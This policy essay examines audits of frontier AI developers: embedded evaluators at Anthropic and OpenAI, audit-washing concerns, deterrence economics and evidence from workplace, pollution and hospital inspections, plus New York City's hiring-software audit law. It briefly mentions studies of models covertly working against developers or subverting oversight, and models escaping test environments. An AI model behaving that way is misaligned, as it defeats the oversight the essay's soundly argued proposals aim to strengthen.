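*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposed in September that every frontier developer give a team of outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. The evaluators would verify that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess its training process as well as its finished models. Anthropic committed to this unilaterally, and Altman quickly pledged that OpenAI would match it.

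Under the original terms, according to Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026), evaluators would have desks, badges and company computers, with permissions comparable to those of Anthropic's internal risk teams. They could talk to employees directly and publish their conclusions without the company's editorial control. Anthropic could remove sensitive information, but not a finding just because it was unfavourable. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes Amodei as saying that such evaluators could check a company's practices "at the level of nuts and bolts".

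Amodei cites banking as a precedent, since supervisors sometimes work on site alongside a bank's employees. The comparison helps explain the evaluators' access but is misleading about their authority, because bank supervisors represent a regulator and the bank cannot choose them or send them away. Under the voluntary scheme, the developer chooses the evaluators and agrees the terms with them. Amodei has called on governments to make embedded evaluators compulsory, which could reduce this difference, depending on who appoints them.

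**Anthropic.** Anthropic's first embedded evaluator is Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, leads the work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will fund this work directly and is discussing pilots with nonprofits that would fund their own work. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the developers they assess. Accenture would seem to fail that test because it has an arrangement to promote Anthropic's tools. In November, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that work with embedded evaluators had begun, and listed them among five principles for legislation.

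**OpenAI.** On November 16, OpenAI signed agreements with four organizations. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company's promise of access to "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", including source code, training data and monitoring systems. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi, collects the terms, which are narrower than that promise might suggest.

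| Assessor | What it examines | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months |
| METR | Misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) | One training run; METR had proposed a broader survey |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks at first; no publishing of results on internal-only models |
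| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | OpenAI's own researchers are the main audience |

These are useful investigations by credible organizations. Apollo, for instance, will test OpenAI's claim that its training did not reward models for subverting oversight. No outsider could assess that claim from the public product. But thezvi points out that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. That check was the first job on Amodei's list, and Illinois will require auditors to do it from 2028.

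Access to employees is also limited. If an employee who is not on an approved list approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that only two of the four assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). She values interviews because employees "help you find your blind spots".

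Apollo may publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This protects OpenAI against rumours but also gives it some control over the evidence most likely to embarrass it. Apollo did win the right to tell readers when OpenAI has declined to confirm something and to explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

OpenAI had recently fired three safety researchers, apparently for sharing information inappropriately during outside safety work. All three had been closely involved in METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and all three regard the November terms as a retreat from Altman's pledge. One of them, Tomek Korbak, called the phrase "employee-like access" an "awkward overpromise". Whether or not the firings were justified, remaining staff may now be more cautious about what they tell an assessor. OpenAI responded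 that embedded evaluations have no agreed standards yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

The right to publish was in dispute at both companies. In Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, two people familiar with the talks said that Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict editorial control on October 5, weeks after both had promised evaluators independence. By October 8, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed. Anthropic told Reuters that evaluators it had worked with before control their own conclusions and what they publish, but that it reserves the right to approve reports by firms new to the role. OpenAI denied seeking approval over the full text of reports.

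An evaluator who knows how a model is trained has information that competitors would pay a great deal for, and some of that information helps show whether the model is dangerous. One proposal for protecting companies' secrets would stop a team embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. This would spread the field's few experts thinly and make it harder for anyone to compare companies' practices.

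This took less than three months, so judging embedded evaluation by its first contracts would be unfair. But once the evaluators needed the developers' consent, the developers offered much less than their chief executives had promised in public. That strengthens the case for a legal right of access, which advocates of public inspection have wanted from the start.

### Audits as window dressing

A third camp fears that a weak audit can be worse than none. It expects the checks to be shallow, the public to read a pass as proof of safety, and companies to use the pass to deflect blame or stricter rules. Ellen Goodman and Julia Trehu, writing for the German Marshall Fund in 2022, called this "audit-washing".

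In *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, Guha, Lawrence and colleagues ask whether the technology exists to comply with a proposed rule and whether the government has the capacity to run it. A rule that fails either test may become "window dressing" or even backfire. When they wrote, they found no US agency with the position or resources to audit AI. Relying on outside auditors instead means trusting their independence and accuracy, which the authors call "notoriously difficult".

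They also worry that a rule may target the wrong thing. Their example is the fear that chatbots will help people build biological weapons. They recall a similar panic about amateur synthetic biology in 2010, which faded when the disasters failed to arrive, and they suggest that controls on laboratories and suppliers might do more good than controls on AI models. They doubted that models offered much more than a library could, but GPT-5.5 has since beaten the human experts on SecureBio's virology test, which weakens that part of their argument. A high test score doesn't show that a model can help someone build a weapon, though, and controls on suppliers may be worthwhile whatever happens to AI audits.

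Companies can also game an audit without breaking the rules. In his commentary on Amodei's second essay, thezvi doubts that anyone could specify a risk report that a determined company couldn't easily manipulate. He says that Anthropic wrote one framework to satisfy California's SB 53 while keeping a separate policy, and reads this as a sign that companies will write one document for the law and another "for real" if they have to. An auditor who checked only the legal document could truthfully report full compliance and miss the policy that guides the company's decisions. There may be innocent reasons for having two documents, such as a law that covers fewer topics than the company wants to, but the auditor would still need to see both.

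Most people who hold this view do not want to abolish audits. Guha and colleagues describe the trade-off in auditing as "Effective but Expensive" and encourage policymakers to explore ways to oversee third-party auditors. They also want developers to report harmful events, and they warn against creating an AI super-agency. While thezvi welcomes OpenAI's four assessments, he insists that they fall short of the pledge.

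The weakest premise is probably that the public would be healthily sceptical without audits. People would still have the companies' own safety reports, and METR found that at least one of those understated what was happening. A bad audit is clearly harmful if it displaces something better, for example by persuading legislators that the problem is solved or by weakening a victim's lawsuit. A shallow audit that does neither could still leave the public slightly better informed.

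### Too early and too costly

Opponents of mandatory audits point out that nobody yet knows how to do them well. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, told NPR that people have not worked out how to evaluate even the simplest form of AI effectively, and that evaluations become less accurate as systems grow more complex. She called evaluating many interacting agents "a mess". If a legislature requires a test before anyone knows how to design it, companies may spend years producing results that mean little, and the law will be slow to change when a better test is developed.

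Amodei used to find this persuasive, and he still states the case well. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* he recalls that in 2023 and 2024 people could foresee the risks but not their exact form. Regulators often lack the information to make complicated trade-offs, and a technology's effects can be hard to predict until it is too late to manage them easily. Rules written in those years could have created pointless work while missing the real dangers. Anthropic therefore supported transparency laws, hoping the information they produced would allow better-targeted rules later.

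Cost is a separate complaint. State laws use revenue thresholds to spare small companies, but the legal publication Lawfare notes that start-ups dispute whether these thresholds free them from higher compliance burdens. One possible reason is that a large customer under pressure to show its own diligence may ask a small supplier for the same paperwork. Large developers can absorb the cost of an audit more easily, and Guha and colleagues worry that some AI rules would entrench the leading companies.

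Trade groups such as the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet add that each state is writing its own rules. If California adopts the baseline standards its expert panel wants, a developer could have to pay for separate audits of the same conduct in California and Illinois and get different results. When rules differ only in strictness, as with deadlines for reporting an incident, the developer can comply with all of them by following the strictest, but conflicting audit methods would be harder to reconcile.

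The White House shares much of this outlook. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order calling for a "minimally burdensome" national framework to replace differing state laws. The September 2026 accord left safety measures to the companies. Amodei publicly fought a 2025 attempt to block state laws without passing a federal one. He now wants any federal law mainly to set a minimum standard that states can exceed.

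He has also changed his mind about timing, because he thinks the risks are now plain. The hacking ability of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, convinced him that AI could disrupt banks and infrastructure. That answers the objection that the dangers are speculative, but it does not make the tests any better. Stein and colleagues address the weakness of the tests by advising public bodies to carry out audits now, partly to build the missing expertise and science of evaluation. If standards come mostly from practice, a government that waits for them may wait a long time. The sensible compromise might be to require access and honest reporting early, and set the pass marks once people know how.

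### Where the views meet and part

The four camps agree more than they appear to. Even the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own industry body, sees a use for outside assessors. Amodei, who runs one of the companies, has written that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution". Brundage et al., Stein et al. and Guha et al. all want someone to oversee the auditors. Critics of weak audits and the trade groups both have a low opinion of current evaluation science, though the critics worry that passing an audit will mean too little, while the trade groups worry about the cost to companies.

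The remaining disagreements turn largely on five questions of fact.

- Do rare checks deter? An annual audit with modest penalties is worth having if companies behave better because someone might look. Those who call audits window dressing expect companies to prepare for the visit and carry on as before, and supporters of permanent staff on site doubt that a yearly visit is enough.
- Do credentials track quality? Licensing developers or accrediting auditors helps only if those who hold the credential are safer or more competent than those who don't. Otherwise it mainly keeps newcomers out.
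- Do paid auditors tell the truth? Supporters of private auditing think that disclosure, waiting periods and the threat of losing accreditation can outweigh the wish to keep a client. Supporters of public inspection would rather remove the client relationship from the most dangerous tests.
- Do differing rules drag standards down? Developers might move towards the most lenient state, or they might adopt the strictest state's rules everywhere to save trouble. The case for letting states go beyond a federal floor is much stronger if they do the latter.
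- Can anyone audit a frontier developer at all? Brundage and colleagues say that the two highest of their four levels of assurance are not yet feasible. Optimists think the lower levels are already worth requiring, while sceptics doubt that an auditor who cannot rule out deception by the company can offer the public much assurance.

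## Whether rare inspections change behaviour

An annual audit could make a developer safer in two ways. The auditor might find a problem and get the company to fix it, or the company might avoid the problem because it expects to be audited. Economists call this second effect deterrence. A regime with few inspections relies heavily on deterrence because most violations will happen when no inspector is present. No US law has yet subjected a frontier developer to a compulsory annual audit, so the evidence has to come from factories, polluting plants and hospitals.

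### The basic arithmetic

The standard model comes from Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1974), an essay that the economist first published in 1968. Becker assumed that people break the law when they expect to gain more from it than from the other ways they could use their time and money. In *Implementing Environmental Regulation* (Heyes, 2000), a survey of later research, the same reasoning applies to companies, which treat fines as one more cost of doing business. A company that cares only about its average result will comply when

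p × F ≥ G

where p is the detection probability, F is the penalty, and G is what the company gains from the violation, including any costs it avoids.

If p is 0.2, a violator has a one-in-five chance of having to pay, so a $1 million penalty has an expected cost of $200,000 and deters only violations worth that much or less. If skipping a safety test gets a model to market early and brings in $50 million, the penalty would have to be $50 million divided by 0.2, or $250 million. The table applies the formula to some maximum penalties in current law.

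| Maximum penalty | Largest gain deterred if 1 violator in 20 pays | If 1 in 5 pays | If every violator pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million (first violation in Illinois) | $50,000 | $200,000 | $1 million |
| $3 million (later violation in Illinois) | $150,000 | $600,000 | $3 million |
| $300 million (EU, for a company with $10 billion in turnover) | $15 million | $60 million | $300 million |

Even if auditors caught every violation, the Illinois penalty would not deter a first violation worth $50 million to a developer. A court might count each late test as a separate violation, but even at the maximum rates, it would take 18 violations for the total penalty to exceed $50 million.

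The detection probability, p, is also easy to overestimate. Even with a yearly audit, p is below 1 unless the auditor always notices the violation and the regulator always acts on it. If the auditor notices a given violation 40% of the time and the attorney general acts on half of the findings, p is 0.2. Doubling the number of visits will not raise p much if the auditor misses the same violation each time.

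Long-running violations are riskier for a company than brief ones. With an independent one-in-five chance of detection each year, a violation that continues for five years has about a 67% chance of being detected. A developer that cuts corners on a single release may face only a one-in-five chance.

Courts can also take away the gain, as California's attorney general wants to do with any profits OpenAI made from risky practices. Taking away the gain alone cannot deter a company that might escape detection, because at worst the company ends up where it started. To deter the company in the $50 million example, the court would have to take back the $50 million and add a $200 million fine.

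Becker noticed that if offenders respond only to the probability of detection multiplied by the fine (p × F), a government can apparently save money by catching almost nobody and fining those few enormously. This is because inspectors cost money, whereas a fine only moves money from one party to another. With a detection probability of one in a thousand, a fine of $50 billion would deter the $50 million violation.

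Heyes gives several reasons why governments cannot set fines this high. Statutes often cap fines, a huge penalty that hardly anyone pays looks arbitrary, and no company can pay more than it has. Becker also reports that experienced judges commonly believe the chance of punishment matters more than its severity. In his model, this is true only if offenders like taking risks, as some founders of technology companies could well do.

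According to Heyes, once a company has decided to violate a rule, the extent of the violation depends on how much more it would pay for a worse one. Suppose a developer would be fined $1 million for running a biology test a week late and the same amount for skipping it. Once the test is late, the fine gives the developer no reason to run it. Illinois sets only maximum penalties, so a judge could impose a smaller fine for the delay, and would be wise to do so.

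### Why firms comply anyway

According to *Regulatory dealing*, firms comply with US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) rules a significant portion of the time, even though the agency rarely pursues the violations it observes and the expected penalties are small compared with the cost of complying. This is puzzling because weighing only those penalties against that cost would lead many companies to ignore their regulators.

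Firms may comply less than the official figures suggest. As Heyes (1998) points out, a compliance rate of 70% means only that inspectors have not established a violation at 70% of firms. In 1979, the US General Accounting Office estimated that only 3% of the sources officially classed as fully compliant with air pollution limits really were. A White House study estimated that 65% of industrial sources were in violation, but only 11% of the time, with excess emissions equal to 10% of the standard. Similarly, an AI developer may have a clean record because nobody has examined it closely.

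In 1988, the economist Winston Harrington proposed an explanation for why some firms still comply when inspections are rare. As Gray and Shadbegian (2005) describe his model, the regulator divides firms into a cooperative group that gets few inspections and an uncooperative group that faces much heavier enforcement. Firms move between the groups according to what inspectors find, so a firm caught breaking the rules risks heavier enforcement later as well as the immediate fine.

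For example, suppose compliance costs a firm $300,000 a year, the fine is $1 million, and inspectors catch a fifth of violators in the lenient group. The expected fine is $200,000, so the firm violates. Now suppose a firm that gets caught must also spend three years in the strict group, where constant inspections cost it an extra $200,000 a year in staff time and disruption. Getting caught now costs $1.6 million. A fifth of that is $320,000, so it becomes cheaper to comply. The regulator has changed the firm's behaviour without raising the fine or inspecting the lenient group more often.

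The extra burden of inspections in the strict group matters in this example. Without it, the firm would do best to cheat while in the lenient group and comply only while in the strict one, so the regulator would get compliance part of the time.

Harrington's model also assumes that firms are identical and that the regulator knows what compliance costs them. *Enforcement leverage when penalties are restricted* (Raymond, 1999) showed that the results may not hold without those assumptions. In the example above, a firm with compliance costs of $400,000 would still violate. *An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement* (Cason and Gangadharan, 2006) tested the model in a laboratory, where participants moved between two groups with different inspection rates and fines. Their compliance changed less sharply than the model predicts, which Cason and Gangadharan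 attribute to the limits of people's reasoning.

There are also rival explanations. According to Gray and Shadbegian, researchers outside economics emphasize social norms and company cultures that encourage obedience to the law. *Regulatory dealing* argues that the agency tolerates some violations to get better compliance elsewhere.

If firms comply mainly because of norms, clear public standards could improve AI developers' behaviour even with small fines. If they comply because they fear closer scrutiny, the law needs a stricter regime to move offenders into. Illinois triples the maximum penalty for later violations but requires the same annual audit of every large developer, whatever its record. It could instead require a developer that broke its safety framework to host full-time evaluators for two years. That would be a serious burden for a company that guards its secrets, and it would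 assign the field's few experts to the developers they had most reason to inspect.

### When the harm is bigger than the company

Companies can also be sued after an accident, but the threat of a lawsuit deters too little when a company could cause more harm than it can pay for, as Shavell showed in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). Someone with $30,000 treats a liability of $100,000 as if it were $30,000, because nobody can collect the rest. In Shavell's industrial example, an electricity company with $100 million in assets might build a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars in losses, because the company itself can lose at most $100 million.

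In Shavell's model, a company chooses how much to spend on care, x. The chance of an accident, q(x), falls as it spends more. The best amount for society minimizes

x + q(x) × L

where L is the harm from an accident. But a company with assets of A, if A is less than L and the company is indifferent to risk, will minimize

x + q(x) × A.

Suppose a developer with $5 billion could cause $100 billion in harm, and a $100 million safety programme would cut the chance of this from 1% to 0.5%. The programme would prevent $500 million in expected harm but save the company only $25 million in expected liability, because it could lose at most $5 billion. A conscientious developer might pay for the programme anyway, but fear of a lawsuit would not be enough reason to do so.

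Companies can also reduce the assets at stake. Heyes cites evidence that large American firms have put their most environmentally risky activities into subsidiaries with few assets.

A large AI developer could probably pay for $1 billion in damage, which is roughly the threshold at which Illinois defines financial harm as a catastrophe. But no company could come close to paying for the harm from an engineered pandemic.

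If the person with $30,000 buys $100,000 of liability insurance, 70% of the premium pays for losses that would otherwise fall on the victims. Many people in that position will sensibly buy less cover or none. A government can make insurance compulsory, but Shavell found that this leads companies to take the right amount of care only if insurers can observe how careful the companies are. If insurers cannot, a fully insured company has less reason to be careful than an uninsured one. An honest audit could give insurers this information, which supports Brundage and colleagues' proposals to link audits and insurance. Compulsory insurance combined with a worthless audit could make companies less careful.

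Under a negligence rule, a company that took proper care owes nothing for an accident. A company with limited assets therefore has a stronger incentive to take care than under a rule that makes it pay for every accident. California's SB 813 might help by making an audit relevant evidence in court, provided the audit standard resembles proper care.

An inspector can fine a developer for skipping a precaution before anyone gets hurt, while the company can still afford the fine. Shavell counts direct safety regulation among the remedies for this reason, but notes that its value depends on how well the regulator can work out which precautions to require. This dependence is a serious limitation for frontier AI.

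### More inspections, or better targets

In an experiment with an environmental regulator in India, doubling the inspection rate for a randomly chosen group of industrial plants increased their compliance only slightly (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018, *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*). The regulator had to assign the extra visits at random. The sample was 960 plants in the state of Gujarat, according to a summary, also titled *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, by J-PAL, the research network involved.

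Judged by the number of inspections and citations, the programme would have looked successful. In an earlier version of the study, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2014) reported that plants in the programme were more than twice as likely as the others both to be inspected and to be cited for violating pollution standards. But the regulator was no more likely to identify the extreme polluters, whose emissions were five times the standard.

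Duflo and colleagues think poor targeting explains the weak effect. When the regulator decided which plants to inspect, half of the plants got less than one inspection a year, while those it expected to be dirtiest might get ten. In simulations based on the experiment, inspections that the regulator chose reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones. The regulator evidently had some idea of where to look, but its information was still poor, and the researchers concluded that better monitoring would reduce emissions.

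Random inspections had better results in California. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 workplaces that the state's safety agency had inspected at random with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not chosen. In testimony to Congress, Levine (2012) reported that the inspected firms had 9% fewer injuries and 26% lower workers' compensation costs. There was no detectable effect on employment, wages or sales.

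Random selection makes this finding much more credible. Inspectors usually go where they expect trouble, so a simple comparison could make inspections appear to cause injuries. It could also make inspections appear to cause an improvement that would have followed an unusually bad year anyway. According to *OSHA Inspections Low Cost RCT Summary* (2014), even statistical matching can produce highly inaccurate estimates.

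The results from California and Gujarat are compatible. Levine and colleagues compared workplaces that received a random inspection with workplaces that did not, whereas Duflo and colleagues added visits to a system that already sent inspectors to the worst plants. Inspectors at an ordinary workplace may also find hazards that are cheap to fix, such as a missing machine guard, while an extreme polluter might need expensive new equipment.

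The California study measured what happened after an inspection. It could not show whether the mere chance of an inspection made workplaces safer, because both groups had faced that chance. Advocates of rare inspections need evidence of this deterrent effect, particularly in industries where most firms go years without an inspection.

A regulator could have every frontier developer audited each year, so targeting means choosing what to examine inside each company. An auditor who divides time evenly among the ten topics of an Illinois safety framework could find more minor violations but miss the worst ones, as happened in Gujarat. Auditors could use developers' own risk summaries to help identify the most dangerous internal projects, but they would need other leads as well.

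### Surprise and presence

The best evidence on surprise inspections comes from American hospitals. The Joint Commission, which accredits them, arrives unannounced every 18 to 36 months and stays for a week. A hospital that loses its accreditation can face censure or closure, according to AcademyHealth.

*Patient Mortality During Unannounced Accreditation Surveys at US Hospitals* (Barnett, Olenski and Jena, 2017) investigated whether patients fared better during unannounced inspections. It used Medicare admissions at 1,984 hospitals from 2008 to 2012 (Fierce Healthcare, *The upside of surprise Joint Commission surveys*) and compared patients admitted during an inspection with those admitted in the three weeks before or after it.

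Of the patients admitted during inspections, 7.03% died within 30 days, compared with 7.21% of those admitted in other weeks, according to Healthcare Dive. The difference was larger at major teaching hospitals, where mortality fell from 6.41% to 5.93%. After adjustment, Barnett and colleagues estimated the fall there at 0.38 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.03 to 0.74, so the true effect could be very small. Hospitals do not seem to have lowered mortality by turning away the sickest people, since the number of admissions did not change significantly and The Rheumatologist reported no meaningful difference in patients' characteristics.

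It is unclear what the hospitals did differently. Miller reports in *Under Scrutiny* that the effect did not seem directly related to what inspectors focus on, such as infections caught in hospital. The researchers suggested that clinicians were more vigilant. According to Medical Xpress' *Hospital patients less likely to die when accreditation surveys are underway* (2017), Jena called a visit "an enormous fire drill" and had thought it entirely possible that the distraction would make care worse.

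The improvement was at least partly temporary, because the inspection weeks looked better than a comparison period that included the weeks just afterwards. The Joint Commission responded by urging hospitals to treat every week like inspection week, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Patient mortality drops during inspections*. Inspections every two or three years had evidently not been enough to make hospitals do so.

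Barnett and colleagues studied only unannounced visits, so they could not measure how much the surprise added. They also measured what happened during the visits, when hospital staff already knew the inspectors were there. The study is therefore better evidence of the effect of an inspector's presence than of surprise.

There is still a good argument for surprise inspections, because an announced visit gives a company time to tidy up. A company that does not know the date must either stay ready or risk being caught unprepared. But hospitals can prepare for surprise visits too, and now often train staff in "survey readiness". Some of that preparation probably benefits patients, and some may only help staff answer the inspectors' questions.

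The Illinois audits are unlikely to be unannounced, because the developer hires the auditor and arranges access. Advance notice may be acceptable for violations that leave lasting records, since an auditor can check months later when a company ran a test, and altering the records would be much more serious than running the test late. The auditor could also announce the date without saying which model, test or decision the audit would trace. Unannounced audits would be more useful for checking everyday practices, such as how quickly engineers respond when a monitoring system reports that a model is misbehaving.

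Embedded evaluators would in effect make every week inspection week. The hospital results give some reason to expect better behaviour while evaluators are present. However, staff who can be vigilant for a week may not keep it up for a year, and they might get used to the evaluators.

### Concealment and self-reporting

A company that fears inspection can become safer, or it can spend money on becoming harder to inspect, which Heyes calls investment in "uninspectability". A factory might build clean dummy areas to lower the odds that an inspector samples the dirty part. In the United States, EPA inspectors had to begin inspections from outside a firm's fence, using remote sensors, so a polluter could protect itself by buying more land.

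In Heyes's 1993 model, more frequent inspections or harsher penalties encourage firms to hide, and can even increase pollution. More thorough inspections have the opposite effect, because concealment works less well against a careful inspector. Heyes therefore recommended fewer but more thorough inspections than the usual models suggest. The result is theoretical, but it is a reason not to judge an audit regime by the number of visits.

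An AI developer could hide risks from auditors at little expense. Its managers could discuss risky decisions aloud instead of in writing, or avoid a test whose result might oblige them to delay a release. A quick quarterly check of documents would miss both. An annual audit with long interviews might catch them, but its findings would soon be out of date because developers release new models so often.

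Companies can also spend money on lawyers after an inspector finds a problem. Heyes discusses models in which tougher rules lead firms to fight harder in court, and in some cases to pollute more. William Reilly, a former head of the EPA, said, "Four out of every five decisions I make are contested in court". Lawyers will have less to argue about if a rule is clear and easy to verify. They could argue at length over Illinois's phrase "substantially complied".

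Regulators can also require companies to report their own violations. Heyes describes work by Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell showing that this can save enforcement resources, because the regulator doesn't have to look for violations that firms report. But the firm has to prefer reporting to silence. If hiding an incident carries a $1 million penalty and a one-in-five chance of discovery, a developer guided only by money will report it if doing so costs less than $200,000. The publicity and lawsuits that follow a report could easily cost more than that. Regulators can make reporting more attractive by treating honest reports leniently, finding more of the hidden incidents, or raising the penalty for hiding them.

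### Publicity and fines

Publicity can spread the effect of an inspection to companies that no inspector has visited. In 2009, the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) began issuing press releases about workplaces that broke safety rules. It sent them to local media and trade publications when the fine was at least $40,000, according to Safety+Health's *‘Regulation by Shaming’*.

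OSHA normally issued a press release about a workplace only if its fines were above a cutoff. Workplaces with fines just above and just below the cutoff are likely to be similar, which allowed Johnson (2020), in *Regulation by Shaming*, to separate the effect of publicity from that of the violation. Johnson found that publicity about one workplace led others to improve their compliance substantially and have fewer injuries. OSHA would have needed 210 additional inspections to achieve the same improvement in compliance as one press release.

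Compliance is hard to measure in such a study because only inspected workplaces have a record of violations. If a press release changed where inspectors went, the violations they found could change even if safety did not. Johnson works through this problem in an appendix to *Regulation by Shaming*. The fall in injuries makes the result more convincing, since people can get hurt whether or not an inspector visits.

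Johnson found signs that employers were trying to avoid costly reactions from their workers. If so, publicity should work best where workers hear about violations and have some bargaining power. The American Economic Association notes that weaker unions and struggling local newspapers might reduce the effect, although workers can also use social media.

These conditions could make publicity effective for AI developers, because the press covers them closely and many of their researchers could find another job quickly. But the reports need to contain something worth publicizing. OSHA named the workplace and announced a fine, whereas an Illinois developer will redact its own audit report, and the state's annual incident reports will be anonymous. A regulator that wanted the benefits Johnson found would name the company and publish its specific violations, leaving out details that could help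 an attacker.

Fines seem to matter beyond the publicity they attract. In a study of environmental enforcement, Shimshack and Ward (2005) found that an additional inspection affected compliance much less than an additional fine. Non-monetary sanctions had no detectable effect. These findings are consistent with Johnson's, because OSHA's press releases were about workplaces that had also received substantial fines.

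Developers could therefore learn more from the first fine for breaking an AI safety framework than from several uneventful audits. The fine might also affect their behaviour in places with weaker enforcement. If a developer used the same framework in Illinois, New York and California, one fix would apply in all three states, and its competitors would learn from the case wherever they were based. The effect would be weaker if a company could confine the improvement to one state, for example by changing only the documents it files there.

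### How frontier developers differ

The field studies covered hundreds or thousands of sites, but there are only a handful of frontier AI developers, so far fewer companies could learn from another's punishment. Johnson's estimate that one press release improves compliance as much as 210 inspections depends on the release influencing many other workplaces, so there is no reason to expect the same ratio in AI.

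Injuries and deaths are also common enough to count. If inspections in California had not worked, the injury figures could have shown it within a few years. AI catastrophes are too rare for that. Suppose each of five developers has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year, and audits would halve it. The chance of ten years without a catastrophe would be about 61% without audits and 78% with them. Because such a decade is likely either way, it would be little evidence of whether the audits had worked. Regulators would have to rely on near misses, such as models escaping from test environments, and the companies control much of the information about those.

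Inspectors in other industries can generally check for something definite, such as a missing machine guard or the measured emissions from a chimney. Whether an AI developer's precautions are adequate is more open to dispute, and deterrence is weaker when a company can reasonably expect to argue that it did nothing wrong.

How much an inspection must reduce risk to count as a success depends on the size of the possible harm. An inspection that cuts workplace injuries by 9% is very successful. Reducing the chance of an engineered pandemic by 9% would also be very valuable, but it would not justify telling the public that a developer was safe.

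Severe harm also weakens the threat of later punishment. Harrington's regulator can put a violator under stricter supervision next year, and a polluter can pay for some of the damage. Neither helps much after a catastrophe that kills thousands of people or bankrupts the company responsible. The inspector has to find the problem while the company can still fix it, and somebody needs the authority to make the company stop until it does. An Illinois auditor will not have that authority, and the audit report may arrive months after the model's release.

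## New York City's audit law for hiring software

Since July 2023, New York City has required audits of the AI software that employers use to screen people for jobs and promotions. The audit checks whether the software favours people of one sex or of certain races. Researchers have searched for the audits and analysed their contents, and state officials have reviewed the city's enforcement. No law on frontier AI developers has a comparable record yet.

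### What the law requires

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* allows an employer to use an "automated employment decision tool" only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the results on its website. At least 10 business days before using the tool, it must also tell applicants who live in the city what the tool will assess.

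The audit is mostly arithmetic. The auditor works out what share of each group the tool selects, then calculates an impact ratio:

impact ratio = selection rate of the group ÷ selection rate of the most selected group

In the city's worked example, a tool selects 412 of 797 white applicants (52%) and 170 of 390 Black applicants (44%), so the impact ratio for Black applicants is 0.84. If a tool gives scores instead of selecting people, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median.

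Federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact. This "four-fifths rule" is a rule of thumb, and Local Law 144 does not adopt it or any other pass mark. An employer whose tool scores 0.5 can publish the figure and keep using the tool, unless another anti-discrimination law prohibits it. The required review is therefore closer to an evaluation than to an audit against a standard.

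The employer hires the auditor. The auditor must not have helped develop, distribute or use the tool, and during the audit must not work for or have a financial interest in the employer or the software vendor. Auditors don't need the city's approval, and the city keeps no list of approved auditors, according to Mondaq's *Navigating New York City's Law On Use Of AI In Hiring*.

The fine is at most $500 for a first violation and between $500 and $1,500 for each later one. Each day of unlawful use counts separately, so *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024) puts the theoretical maximum at $547,500 a year. The paper notes that the law does not specify whether to count violations by tool, applicant or job advertisement. The law gives applicants no new right to sue, and the city relies mainly on complaints to find violations.

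### Employers decide whether the law covers them

The law applies only to tools that "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. Under the city's rules, a tool meets this definition only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached another way.

The law covers, for example, an employer that gives the software's score 40% of the weight in a hiring decision and an interview and a written test 30% each. If the employer swaps the weights of the software and the interview, it no longer needs an audit, although the software is the same and may be just as biased. Applicants cannot see the weights, and Wright and colleagues found no formal way to challenge an employer's conclusion that the law does not apply to it.

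### Why a missing audit may not be a violation

In the autumn of 2023, Wright and colleagues had 155 students search for the required documents as if they were applying for jobs. The researchers compiled a list of recent employers of Cornell University graduates, leading internship providers, and employers whose audits they had found in a pilot study. They removed those with no presence near New York and drew 391 at random. The students spent up to 30 minutes on each employer. The researchers checked what the students found and emailed the employers to ask about anything missed.

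| | Employers | Audit reports | Notices to applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| With open jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Without open jobs there | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| Total | 391 | 18 (5%) | 13 (3%) |

Only 11 employers had published both documents. Including employers with known audits probably raised these numbers. But the students did not submit applications, so they could not see notices that employers sent only to applicants.

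These figures look like mass disobedience, but they do not establish it. Wright and colleagues list seven possible reasons for a missing document:

- The employer does not use such a tool.
- It uses one but has not heard of the law.
- It has decided that the law does not cover its tool.
- It is still looking for an auditor or waiting for the results.
- It has an audit but has decided not to publish it.
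- It sends applicants the notice by email or post.
- It has put the document somewhere hard to find.

Some of these are lawful and others are not, and an outsider usually cannot tell which. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". To calculate a compliance rate, they would need to know how many of the 391 employers the law covers. If it covers 20, the 18 audit reports imply 90% compliance, and if it covers 300, they imply 6%. Of the 26 employers that replied to the researchers' emails, 23 said that the law did not apply to them.

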